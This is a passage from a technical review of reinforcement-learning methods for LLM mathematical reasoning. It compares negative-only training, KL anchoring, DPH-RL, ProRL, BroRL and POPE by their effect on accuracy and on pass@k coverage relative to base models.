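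The MATH test set is large enough to support a claim that negative-only training preserves the base model's performance. The base model and the negative-only model each failed on about 155 problems, so they can disagree on at most about 310. This limits the 95% interval for the difference between them to about ±0.7 points. GRPO's deficit of 70 problems is too large to be explained by which problems were in the test set, but Weighted-REINFORCE's deficit of about 10 is well within the margin of error. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, and the study reports only one result per method. MATH is also nearly saturated at this k and closely resembles the training data.

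AIME 2025 is harder but has only 30 problems. The base model solved 14, GRPO 15, the negative-only model 16 and Weighted-REINFORCE 17. Weighted-REINFORCE's gain of three problems is too small to establish an improvement, even if it still solved every problem the base model had solved. The base and negative-only models solved all 40 AMC problems, and Weighted-REINFORCE missed one. The results therefore support the claim that coverage was preserved on MATH, but not the abstract's broader claim that negative-only training improves on the base model at every k up to 256.

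The comparison with GRPO isn't perfectly controlled either. The GRPO and PPO runs included a small penalty for moving away from the base model, while the positive-only and negative-only runs had none. Zhu and colleagues found that positive-only and negative-only training worked better without it. All the methods had a small entropy bonus.

Giving correct rollouts less weight doesn't always preserve coverage on harder benchmarks, especially in long runs. The baseline in *Understanding Diversity Collapse* also gave them less weight, with the same base model and training set, but it still lost coverage on OlympiadBench and Minerva, and it lost more after 20 epochs than after five.

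The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without a long "thinking" stage. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it without the thinking stage, using up to 64 samples per problem. Negative-only training and GRPO both improved pass@k at every k, while positive-only training lowered it on MATH and AMC23. On MATH, the negative-only model reached 94.0% at k = 1 and 98.0% at k = 64, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. But the untrained model already scored 94.5% and 97.8% in thinking mode. Training probably made an existing ability available without thinking, so the gain is weak evidence that training extended what the model could solve.

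### Changing the weight during training

Instead of fixing λ, Jin and colleagues vary it over the run, a method they call positive-advantage reweighting. It multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a λ between 0 and 1, using one of three schedules:

- The stage-based schedule keeps λ at 0 for the first half of training, then raises it steadily to 1.
- The epoch-wise schedule raises λ in equal steps from 0 in the first epoch to 1 in the last.
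- The entropy-guided schedule starts at 0 and adjusts λ after every step to keep entropy near 0.2.

The entropy-guided rule is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{clip}(\lambda_k - 0.05,\ 0,\ 1) & \text{if } H_k < 0.2 \\ \mathrm{clip}(\lambda_k + 0.05,\ 0,\ 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where H<sub>k</sub> is the entropy at step k. When entropy is too low, training reinforces correct answers less.

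The table compares these schedules with positive-only and negative-only training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using four updates per batch. It covers the same 872 mathematics problems as before, and the number solved is again calculated from the pass@64 percentages. The last two columns give pass@64 in per cent on code and instruction following.

| Model | Final entropy | Mean accuracy (%) | Problems solved in 64 samples | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
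|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 20.4 | 707 | 30.1 | 80.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 677 | 34.6 | 70.4 |
| Positive only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 679 | 33.5 | 71.6 |
| Negative only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 726 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| Stage-based | 0.330 | 44.8 | 728 | 32.0 | 60.9 |
| Epoch-wise | 0.052 | 45.0 | 712 | 33.5 | 66.4 |
| Entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7 | 724 | 33.8 | 66.1 |

In mathematics, the model trained only on wrong answers solved 19 more problems than the base model, and the one trained only on right answers solved 28 fewer, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' findings. The reweighting schedules kept coverage at k = 64 at or above the base model's, without the loss of accuracy that came with training only on wrong answers. However, these results come from single runs, and plain GRPO with one update per batch solved slightly more problems.

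The entropy-guided schedule and the adaptive entropy bonus both had a target entropy of 0.2 and finished close to it, but the model trained with the bonus solved fewer problems (690). Lowering the weight of correct answers was the better way to reach that entropy here.

Negative-only training seriously hurt performance outside mathematics. It lowered pass@64 on IF-Eval by 18 points, compared with 10 for plain GRPO, and was the only method in the study to score below the base model on LiveCodeBench. The reweighting schedules avoided the loss on code but still did worse than GRPO on IF-Eval. Penalties on wrong mathematics answers change parameters that other tasks use, and the training data contain nothing that would correct the damage.

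This experiment tests only part of Zhu and colleagues' method. It keeps GRPO's advantages, which are zero when every rollout in a group is wrong, so the model in its negative-only run learned nothing from such groups. Zhu and colleagues switched off reward normalization because it would have turned identical rewards of −1 into zeros. A developer who only scales down the positive advantages in GRPO code will get the reweighting, but the model still won't learn from groups where every rollout is wrong.

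*Don't Waste Mistakes* introduces LENS, a method that gets a training signal from wrong answers by giving them nonzero rewards that depend on the model's confidence in them. LENS outperformed GRPO on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, especially on harder problems, but these results don't show whether it affects coverage.

### Weaker models and unstable runs

If penalties work by moving probability to the model's other preferred answers, they should help less when those answers are also poor. This fits Jin and colleagues' results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which starts at 14.6% accuracy on the same benchmarks.

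| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Problems solved in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.6 | 617 |
| Plain GRPO | 21.4 | 672 |
| Positive only | 21.0 | 653 |
| Negative only | 17.1 | 657 |
| Entropy-guided | 21.6 | 656 |

Negative-only training gained 2.5 points in accuracy, little more than a third of GRPO's gain. It solved more problems than the base model, but so did positive-only training, and GRPO solved the most. At k = 64, the difference between positive-only and negative-only training had almost disappeared. The conference version of Zhu and colleagues' study adds the same Llama model and reports that negative-only training improved its pass@k too. Both studies therefore show that negative-only training can improve on a weaker base model, but Jin and colleagues' results give no reason to prefer it to GRPO for such a model.

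The Llama run was also unstable under negative-only training, with entropy swinging widely and ending at 2.18, compared with 0.04 for GRPO and 0.19 for the entropy-guided schedule. Zhu and colleagues saw a related problem in their own models, whose performance declined noticeably after hundreds of negative-only updates. Performance did not decline this way under Weighted-REINFORCE, so even a small weight on correct answers seems to help stabilize training. Zhu and colleagues suggest using negative-only training as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning, much as the stage-based schedule does.

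Part of the damage may come from penalizing the sound steps in a wrong answer along with the faulty ones. *ResRL* tries to separate them by comparing the model's internal representation of each token in a wrong answer with a compact summary of the representations from correct answers. It then adjusts the penalty based on the part that doesn't match the summary. The paper reports a 7.0% higher pass@128 on mathematics than negative-only training, but this figure is not a comparison with the base model.

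Weighted-REINFORCE with λ = 0.1 is a safer first trial than negative-only training, because it had nearly the same coverage on MATH and did not decline in longer runs. The trial should include some tasks outside the training domain, since performance can improve in mathematics while declining elsewhere. If entropy keeps climbing, raising λ gives correct answers more weight.

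## Anchoring the model to its starting point

Anchoring penalizes a model for moving away from its base model. Giving wrong answers more weight than right ones changes how the model moves away but doesn't limit how far it goes. The original GRPO included an anchoring penalty, the KL term with coefficient β, but many later recipes omit it. Whether an anchor protects coverage depends on which model's answers the penalty is averaged over and which problems it applies to.

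### Two directions of divergence

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over answers sampled from the trained model. The forward KL divergence averages over answers from the base model:

$$D_{\text{rev}} = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(o\mid q)}\right], \qquad D_{\text{fwd}} = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(o\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}\right]$$

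Papers do not all use the names this way. Zhou, for example, calls the first one "forward".

Suppose a base model gives two correct answers to a problem, X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1, and stops giving Y after training. The table also includes the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model, base and trained, with an equal mixture of the two and averages the results.

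| Probability of Y | Reverse KL | Forward KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.033 |
| 0.000001 | 0.105 | 1.056 | 0.036 |

As Y's probability falls toward zero, reverse KL levels off at 0.105, while forward KL keeps growing. The pull on Y's logit differs even more. Under forward KL, it stays close to 0.1 however rare Y becomes. Under reverse KL, it is about 0.005 when Y's probability is 0.001, and about 0.00001 when it is one in a million. Sampling makes this worse, because at a probability of 0.001, 99.2% of groups of eight rollouts don't contain Y at all.

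However, reverse KL does not have to eliminate Y. When training fully maximizes reward minus β times reverse KL, equally rewarded answers keep their original ratio, as in the earlier example of a common and a rare solution. So if Y disappears, the cause is finite sampling or unequal rewards. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the general rule that, at the optimum, each answer's probability is its base probability times e<sup>r/β</sup>, where r is its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

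Rewards are unequal when one solution method is more reliable than another. Suppose two methods start equally common but succeed 90% and 60% of the time. With β = 0.04, the better method is e<sup>0.3/0.04</sup>, or about 1,800, times as common as the other at the optimum, and the other keeps 0.06% of the probability. With forward KL and the same coefficient, it would keep about 6%.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that with a KL or JS penalty, the optimum puts almost all the probability on the best strategy if the reward gap between it and the next best is large enough relative to the penalty weight β. In their experiments with Qwen and Phi models, GRPO's accuracy collapsed late in training with either penalty. The theorem shows that a fixed penalty can be too weak, but a stronger one might still work, though with lower accuracy.

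### What the usual penalty costs

That loss in performance is one reason to drop the penalty. Another is DAPO's argument that long reasoning requires a model to move far from its base. *Anchored Policy Optimization* measured the loss on three models. Each cell in the table gives the mean pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, then how many of the 100 problems in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23 were solved in 256 samples. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

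| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.4 / 73 | 27.7 / 79 | 18.8 / 54 |
| GRPO without KL | 42.7 / 69 | 48.7 / 77 | 25.1 / 40 |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 37.8 / 73 | 44.5 / 75 | 22.0 / 44 |
| Anchored Policy Optimization (APO) | 43.6 / 73 | 50.7 / 79 | 25.5 / 44 |

Reverse KL lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. It recovered all four lost problems on Qwen2.5-7B and four of the 14 on Llama, but lost two more on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Applying the penalty only to wrong answers raised that model's accuracy to 46.8%, still below GRPO without KL, and the number of problems it solved stayed at 75.

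APO replaces the penalty with a weaker constraint. Correct rollouts get no anchor, so the model can become more confident in them. For a token with a negative advantage, APO changes the importance ratio to

$$\tilde\rho = 1.05\,\rho - 0.1\,\frac{\sum_{a\in S}\pi_\theta(a)}{\sum_{a\in S}\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}$$

where S contains the base model's eight most likely tokens at that position, leaving out the one under penalty. Lowering this quantity makes the penalized token less likely and the set S as a whole more likely. It doesn't require the model to match the base model's probabilities within S.

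The constraint is good for accuracy but less suited to recovering rare answers, because its pull on each token in S is proportional to the token's current probability. A token the model has almost stopped using therefore gets almost no pull. APO matched the base model's count on both Qwen models and stayed ten problems below it on Llama. Its higher average pass@k on the Qwen models comes from MATH500 and Minerva, where k was only 16.

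### Replaying the base model's answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, a paper accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, use divergences that average over the base model's answers. Their method, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), works as follows:

1. Before training, sample eight answers to each problem from the base model.
2. Call a problem "near-perfect" if at least six answers are correct (seven for Qwen models). Draw one more answer and keep the problem in this set only if that answer is correct too.
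3. Train on the other problems with the clipped GRPO objective and no divergence penalty.
4. On near-perfect problems, replace the reward objective with a forward KL or JS penalty, calculated on the stored answers and multiplied by a coefficient η.

The forward KL version amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers. The JS version weights each stored answer by how its probability has changed. If u is its current probability divided by its original one, the weight is

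$$-\frac{u}{2}\log\frac{2u}{u+1}$$

The JS correction is 0.10 when an answer has lost half its probability, but only 0.003 when it has lost 99.9%. JS therefore corrects moderate losses but does little for answers whose probability is close to zero.

The method adds little computation to a training step. Each step used 256 stored answers alongside 2,048 new rollouts, and the training program did not have to run the base model.

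Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using the BIRD dataset. They also tested it on Spider, which has different databases. The table shows greedy accuracy (one answer, always taking the most likely token) and pass@16, in per cent.

| Training | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 / 75.0 | 71.0 / 93.2 |
| GRPO without KL | 58.5 / 67.7 | 73.0 / 80.6 |
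| Reverse KL | 60.0 / 71.8 | 71.0 / 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 / 71.6 | 77.4 / 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 / 72.4 | 76.0 / 84.1 |
| DPH-RL, JS, anchor on all problems | 57.4 / 76.6 | 71.8 / 90.3 |

On BIRD, forward and reverse KL did about equally well. The direction mattered on Spider, where reverse KL did no better than GRPO at k = 16. Neither standard version of DPH-RL matched the base model's pass@16 on either dataset. Anchoring every problem raised pass@16 above the base model's on BIRD, but accuracy was more than 5 points lower than with the standard JS version. The BIRD figures may be slightly high for all the trained models, because Li and colleagues ran each method three times and kept the run with the best pass@16 on BIRD.

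DPH-RL also stops reward training on problems that the model already solves, which could reduce overtraining even without an anchor. But in an ablation that reduced η from 0.2 to 0.01, the JS version scored only 68.1% on BIRD at k = 16, about the same as GRPO, so most of the benefit came from the penalty.

The strongest result is that DPH-RL preserved skills outside the training data. The base model's average pass@k on six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64, was 60.4%. After SQL training, it fell to 52.4% with GRPO and 48.5% with reverse KL, but was 61.0% with DPH-RL using forward KL and 60.2% using JS.

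When they trained on mathematics instead, DPH-RL solved more problems than the base model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fewer with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested on the same three competitions as in the APO comparison, but with 64 samples. On Qwen, the base model and GRPO each solved 71 of the 100 problems, and both versions of DPH-RL solved 76. Nearly all of the gain came from AMC23, where the base model solved 35 of 40. The base model solved all 40 with 256 samples in the APO tests, so DPH-RL probably made correct answers that the model could already produce more frequent. On Llama, the base model solved 57, GRPO 50, and DPH-RL 55 with forward KL and 53 with JS.

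Other comparisons of forward and reverse KL have produced conflicting results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, possibly because forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked better, but its reference was a modified copy of the current model's distribution rather than the base model.

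The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why forward KL can increase forgetting. In ordinary fine-tuning, the answers come from a new task, and training the model to cover them takes probability away from what it could do before. DPH-RL avoids this by using the base model's own answers, so the source of the answers matters as much as the direction of the KL divergence.

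### Anchoring problems the base model rarely solves

DPH-RL anchors the problems that the base model nearly always solves, while Zhou's per-problem base anchoring anchors those for which the base model gives no correct answer in eight samples. It refreshes these samples every 100 steps. On the anchored problems, it ignores the reward and applies only a reverse KL penalty with a coefficient of 1. All other problems get the ordinary GRPO update.

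At the start of training, the model is identical to the base model, so the anchor has no effect. It takes effect once updates on other problems change the shared parameters. The rule sorts problems only roughly, since a problem with a success rate of 0.05 has only a 34% chance of getting the GRPO update. In Zhou's runs, the rule anchored about 70% of the training problems, and the extra base-model answers increased the number of rollouts by only 1%.

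The penalty averages log π<sub>θ</sub> − log π<sub>base</sub> over the tokens of the trained model's own rollouts, so, like reverse KL, it cannot directly restore an answer that has already vanished from them. Zhou acknowledges this and therefore applies the penalty from the start of training. In code, the log-ratio should act as a negative reward that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, because differentiating the average directly would give a gradient that is close to zero on average.

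On the Omni-MATH test set, anchoring gave a pass@256 of 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% for GRPO. The lead over GRPO was 4.7, 4.8 and 4.6 points in the three pairs of runs. If paired runs varied independently, leads this similar would occur about 1% of the time. Both runs in each pair used the same random seed, which may explain part of the similarity.

### Early stopping and other controls

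Zhou also compared anchoring with simpler remedies, using one run and one setting for each. The results match those from the first run on a separate set of 3,000 problems, so the base model's 69.1% on Omni-MATH is not the right baseline. The last column gives the change in pass@256 on boundary problems, in points.

| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Boundary change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1,000 steps | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
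| Reverse KL on all problems, β = 0.035 | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| Entropy bonus, coefficient 0.012 | 22.9 | 70.8 | −13 |
| Anchor on a random 70% of problems | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| Drop the problems the rule would anchor | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| Stop GRPO at step 300 | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| Per-problem anchoring | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |

Dropping the hard problems raised both scores, and anchoring them instead raised both further. Which problems were anchored also mattered, since anchoring a random 70% lowered pass@1. The exact rule affected coverage less, with pass@256 ranging only from 72.0% to 73.6% across five versions, while pass@1 ranged from 26.1% to 29.5%.

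Early stopping uses the least compute of the remedies in the table. It took 30% of the full run's training steps, and its pass@256 was 1.8 points higher. But Zhou chose step 300 because its pass@1 matched the final model's, and a developer at step 300 would not yet know the final model's pass@1.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accuracy on validation problems levelled off at about 72% after epoch 5, while success on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%. A developer who sees this pattern can use the earliest saved checkpoint whose held-out pass@1 is close to the best. When pass@1 is still rising, as in the longer GRPO runs by Yue and colleagues, stopping early gives up some accuracy.

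The evidence for per-problem anchoring is promising but thin, because it comes from a single-author workshop paper that tested one model on two mathematics benchmarks. The controls were not tuned, so a better KL coefficient or entropy bonus might close some of the gap. The conflicting counts of lost problems discussed earlier also remain unexplained. Developers should therefore check that anchoring beats early stopping and a tuned KL penalty in their own tests before adopting it.

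### Why an anchor might raise coverage

Anchoring can at best preserve the model's original success rate on a problem, so it cannot by itself explain a rise from 69.1% to 73.0%. The rise most likely comes from the GRPO training on the other problems. What the model learns from those problems may make rare correct answers to others more frequent. Plain GRPO may produce similar gains but cancel them with losses elsewhere, and anchoring reduces those losses.

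Zhou's results by class of problem do not confirm this. With anchoring, pass@256 on boundary problems rose by only 1.7 points (95% interval −2.1 to +5.5), and as with plain GRPO, no other class was an obvious source of gains. These figures come from the 3,000-problem set, so they don't strictly contradict the Omni-MATH result, but they don't explain most of its 3.9-point rise. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may also have contributed to that rise, since Yang found that a similar limit hurt base models more than trained ones.

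Sampling the base model many more times on the problems solved only after training, for example 4,096 times each, would help show whether training produced new answers or made existing ones more frequent. If the base model solves most of these problems, training mainly made existing answers more frequent. Training may have produced new solutions to the problems the base model still fails, though it may be able to solve some of them at rates too low for this many samples to detect.

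## Combining remedies in long runs and on hard problems

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of a fairly short training run. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from Nvidia researchers, combines several remedies in a run of thousands of steps. It starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and uses clip-higher, a KL penalty, and dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. The tasks include mathematics, code, science, instruction following, and logic puzzles.

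ProRL also resets the KL penalty periodically. The penalty at first measures how far the model has moved from the base model. At each reset, a copy of the current model becomes the new reference, so the penalty drops to zero and the model can move further. If every stage reached its optimum, each would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e<sup>1/β</sup>, and m stages would end where a single stage with a KL coefficient of β/m would. Resets therefore weaken the pull toward the base model as training goes on. The penalty also stops pulling the model back toward solutions it has already lost, because the new reference lacks them too.

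ProRL's developers argue that narrowing occurs mainly in domains where the base model is already well trained, and that long training can extend a model's abilities elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL question by question. Four of ProRL's eight authors took part in that study.

### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues drew the same number of answers from each trained model and its base model. For most models, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 per question on other tests. For OLMo-2-1B, they drew 256. A question counts as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the base model did. The last column gives the result of the sign test described earlier, applied to the counts of gained and lost questions.

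| Trained model | Questions | Gained | Lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 3,404 | 36 | 163 | < 0.001 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 3,404 | 48 | 175 | < 0.001 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3,404 | 26 | 86 | < 0.001 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 3,404 | 28 | 56 | 0.003 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,950 | 8 | 23 | 0.01 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1,547 | 83 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,950 | 16 | 23 | 0.34 |
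| Kangheng-OVR-7B (images and text) | 1,304 | 3 | 4 | 1.0 |

Losses outnumber gains for all eight models, though chance could explain the difference for the last three. Skywork-OR1-7B, which was trained with the adaptive entropy bonus, shows a loss that Yang's smaller test could not establish. The model's training recipe as a whole therefore did not preserve coverage.

ProRL's second version had a net loss of 53 mathematics questions (3.4 points) and 74 other questions (4.0 points). Yang also found a loss, of about 2 points, at k = 128. Most of the first version's losses in mathematics came from Minerva, where it lost 22 questions and gained none, and OlympiadBench, where it lost 26 and gained three.

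Some of the base model's successes in thousands of attempts are probably lucky guesses. Such guesses are most likely on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, where ProRL's first version lost 26 questions and gained three. Excluding SimpleQA, it still lost 81 questions outside mathematics and gained 28. On LiveCodeBench v5, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass the unit tests, it lost 21 and gained 10 (p ≈ 0.07).

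ProRL lost this coverage without an entropy collapse. Wu and colleagues found that its average token entropy on mathematics rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers, measured over 32 answers per question, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model became less certain of its next token, but its attempts at a question more often reached the same answer. High token entropy therefore does not guarantee coverage, even in a recipe designed to maintain entropy.

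Longer training made matters worse in another of their experiments, which applied DAPO to a 1.5B DeepSeek model and measured pass@256 every 30 steps. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30, compared with the start of training. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with DAPO and once with supervised fine-tuning. On five mathematics benchmarks at k = 256, DAPO gained 45 questions and lost 110, while supervised fine-tuning gained 97 and lost 46. As in the distillation results of Yue and colleagues, the base model could gain coverage by learning from written solutions instead of rewards alone.

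### Tasks with a low starting success rate

The best evidence for ProRL comes from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles that ProRL trained on. The totals in the table do not include these puzzles. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL's first version with the base model on each type of puzzle separately, using up to 16,384 answers per question.

On three question types, ProRL stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts tested: one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a planning task called boxnet, and coloring graphs with 20 vertices. The base model rarely solved these in one attempt, but it solved more of them with more attempts, so its success rate was low rather than zero. On nine other types, both models eventually solved every question. For example, ProRL solved 96% of hard graph-coloring questions in one attempt and the base model only 12%, but both reached 100%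 with 2,048 attempts. On three further types, the base model overtook ProRL. In leg counting, ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%.

Formatting can exaggerate gains on such tasks. The base model often gave a usable answer in a form the checker rejected, such as digits without the required spaces. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the prompts and made the checker accept equivalent forms. ProRL's original scores came from a different procedure, so they may overstate how much new ability the model gained.

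ProRL's remaining lead may come from combining skills more reliably. A model might handle each step of a puzzle fairly well but rarely get every step right in one answer, and training rewards the complete successes. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes work on synthetic tasks that supports this idea. Reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities when earlier fine-tuning had taught basic skills separately, but not when the fine-tuning had taught whole reasoning traces.

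### More rollouts per problem

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, reply that models lose solutions because training samples too few rollouts. (This is not the Liu group that studied training with few examples; six of its members also worked on *The Invisible Leash*.) Their argument considers one choice among many tokens, some right and some wrong, with rewards of +1 and −1. After N samples, one update changes the total probability Q of the right tokens by

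$$\Delta Q = \frac{\eta}{N}\Big[(1-S)(1-Q)\,A + (1+S)\,Q\,B + S\big(Q\,U_{\text{wrong}} - (1-Q)\,U_{\text{right}}\big)\Big]$$

A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the right tokens that training sampled, and B is the same sum for the wrong tokens it sampled. U<sub>right</sub> and U<sub>wrong</sub> are the same sums for the right and wrong tokens it did not sample. S is the total probability of the sampled right tokens minus that of the sampled wrong ones, and η is the learning rate.

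The first two terms are never negative, so only the unsampled tokens can make Q fall. On average, a token with probability p contributes p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p)<sup>N</sup> to the unsampled sums. At p = 0.01, (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> falls from 0.85 with N = 16 samples to 0.006 with N = 512. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, some correct tokens lost probability when N was small, but none did when N was very large.

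This analysis leaves out how training on one problem affects others through shared parameters. Narrowing depends heavily on that effect, so more rollouts might not prevent narrowing even if they protect every solution to the problem being sampled.

A test of the idea on a language model continued training ProRL's second version after it had levelled off at 3,000 steps. One copy kept the old setting of 16 rollouts for each of 512 problems per step, while the other used 512 rollouts for each of 128 problems. The scores are pass@1 in per cent.

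| Training | Hours | Math | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 more steps | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 more steps | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 more steps | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Training with 512 rollouts per problem led by 0.7 to 1.4 points, with slightly less training time. A separate paired test on more than 10,000 problem instances, after about 140 hours of training each, found an average lead of 0.33 points. The p-value was below one in a million, but it accounts only for variation between problems, not between training runs. The 512-rollout setting also used eight times as many rollouts per step and a correspondingly higher learning rate, so the number of rollouts per problem was not the only difference.

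Larger groups also nearly doubled generation speed, from 36.5 to 72.4 answers per second, because the processors spent less time waiting for data from memory. The share of rollouts in groups with both right and wrong answers rose from 41% to 62%.

Liu and colleagues tested only 16 and 512 rollouts, so the best number could be somewhere in between. Their comparisons measure single-answer accuracy. The theory predicts better coverage, but confirming this would require comparing the 512-rollout model with the original base model at large k.

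### Training on problems the model has not solved

Some problems yield no correct rollout even in large groups. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 problems for which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had found no correct answer in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. In a later evaluation, the model's pass@16 on these problems was 7.4%, so not all of them were impossible for it.

Pass@k training did worse on these problems than ordinary pass@1 training, and the results got worse as k increased. Fewer problems had a correct answer among eight attempts, and the average reward was lower. Pass@k had seemed a natural choice because it puts less weight on problems the model already solves and encourages the model to keep trying several approaches.

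Qu and colleagues give two reasons. A group without a correct rollout provides no signal for any k, and when a correct rollout does appear, pass@k training reduces its advantage over the wrong ones. A higher learning rate would not help with the first problem, but it can offset the second, as Chen and colleagues found on mazes, so a fair test should tune the rate for each k.

The result doesn't contradict the large gains of Walder and Karkhanis on ARC-AGI-1, because their models probably found enough early successes for the extra weight on rare ones to matter. Two other changes to the objective, an entropy bonus and a higher upper clipping limit, did no better on the POPE problems. Both sent entropy out of control without making more problems solvable.

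Adding easier problems to the training set slowed progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn reward at the expense of problems that earn none. In a test with two problems, adding an easy problem related to the hard one helped slightly, while adding an unrelated one slowed learning considerably.

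Their own method, POPE, starts some rollouts partway through a known solution:

1. Take a human-written solution and cut it at several evenly spaced points.
2. Find the shortest opening from which the base model reaches a correct answer at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Add this opening to the problem, with an instruction to continue from it.
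4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening.

The model trains only on its own continuations, not on the human-written words. The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 as percentages, all measured without the opening. HMMT 2025 is a mathematics competition.

| Training | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
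| GRPO, hard problems | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the full solutions | 2.0 / 12.4 | 33.9 / 64.1 | 24.5 / 48.1 |
| GRPO, hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| POPE, hard and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

POPE solved more of the hard problems than GRPO, especially when the training set also contained easy ones. Its gain in pass@16 on the hard problems is partly a gain on training data. The competition results are a better test of general ability, but each competition has only 30 problems, so POPE's 10-point lead over GRPO on HMMT amounts to about three problems. None of these results covers large k.

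The benefit carries over to problems without an opening, apparently because going back over the supplied steps teaches the model to reach similar points by itself. When Qu and colleagues instructed the model not to repeat or revisit those steps, it solved more problems with the opening but did worse without it.

The opening that POPE supplies gives the model information that changing the loss cannot. Suppose the model begins a problem in the right way once in a million attempts and then succeeds 10% of the time. A group of eight ordinary rollouts would almost never contain a correct answer, whatever the objective. Eight rollouts that start from the right opening would contain at least one 57% of the time. POPE shows what a model can learn with help from a known solution, while pass@k training, clipping changes and entropy bonuses use only what the model finds by itself.

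The fairest comparison for POPE is with other uses of the same solutions. Fine-tuning on them lowered results on both competitions, probably because terse human solutions differ too much from the model's own long reasoning. Not all written solutions have this effect, since supervised fine-tuning improved results in the study by Wu and colleagues.

### Sampling from noisy copies of the model

Adding noise to the model's parameters is another way to look for new answers, and it needs no known solution. The noise that Venkatkrishna and colleagues add to each parameter has standard deviation

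$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h+\delta)}}$$

where h is an estimate, updated during training, of how sharply the loss curves along that parameter. Parameters that the loss depends on sensitively therefore get less noise. λ sets the overall strength, and δ is a small constant.

The advantage over GRPO in rescued groups lasted throughout training with four noisy models per group, but appeared early and then faded with one noisy model for the whole batch. The noise needs careful tuning. Training with four models per group collapsed when λ was reduced tenfold, which makes the noise about three times as large. Replacing the learned noise with fixed noise of similar size brought the results below GRPO's.

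The method helped on code too. Olmo-3-7B scored 9.5% on LiveCodeBench v6 before reinforcement learning, 13.8% after GRPO and 15.2% with four noisy models per group.

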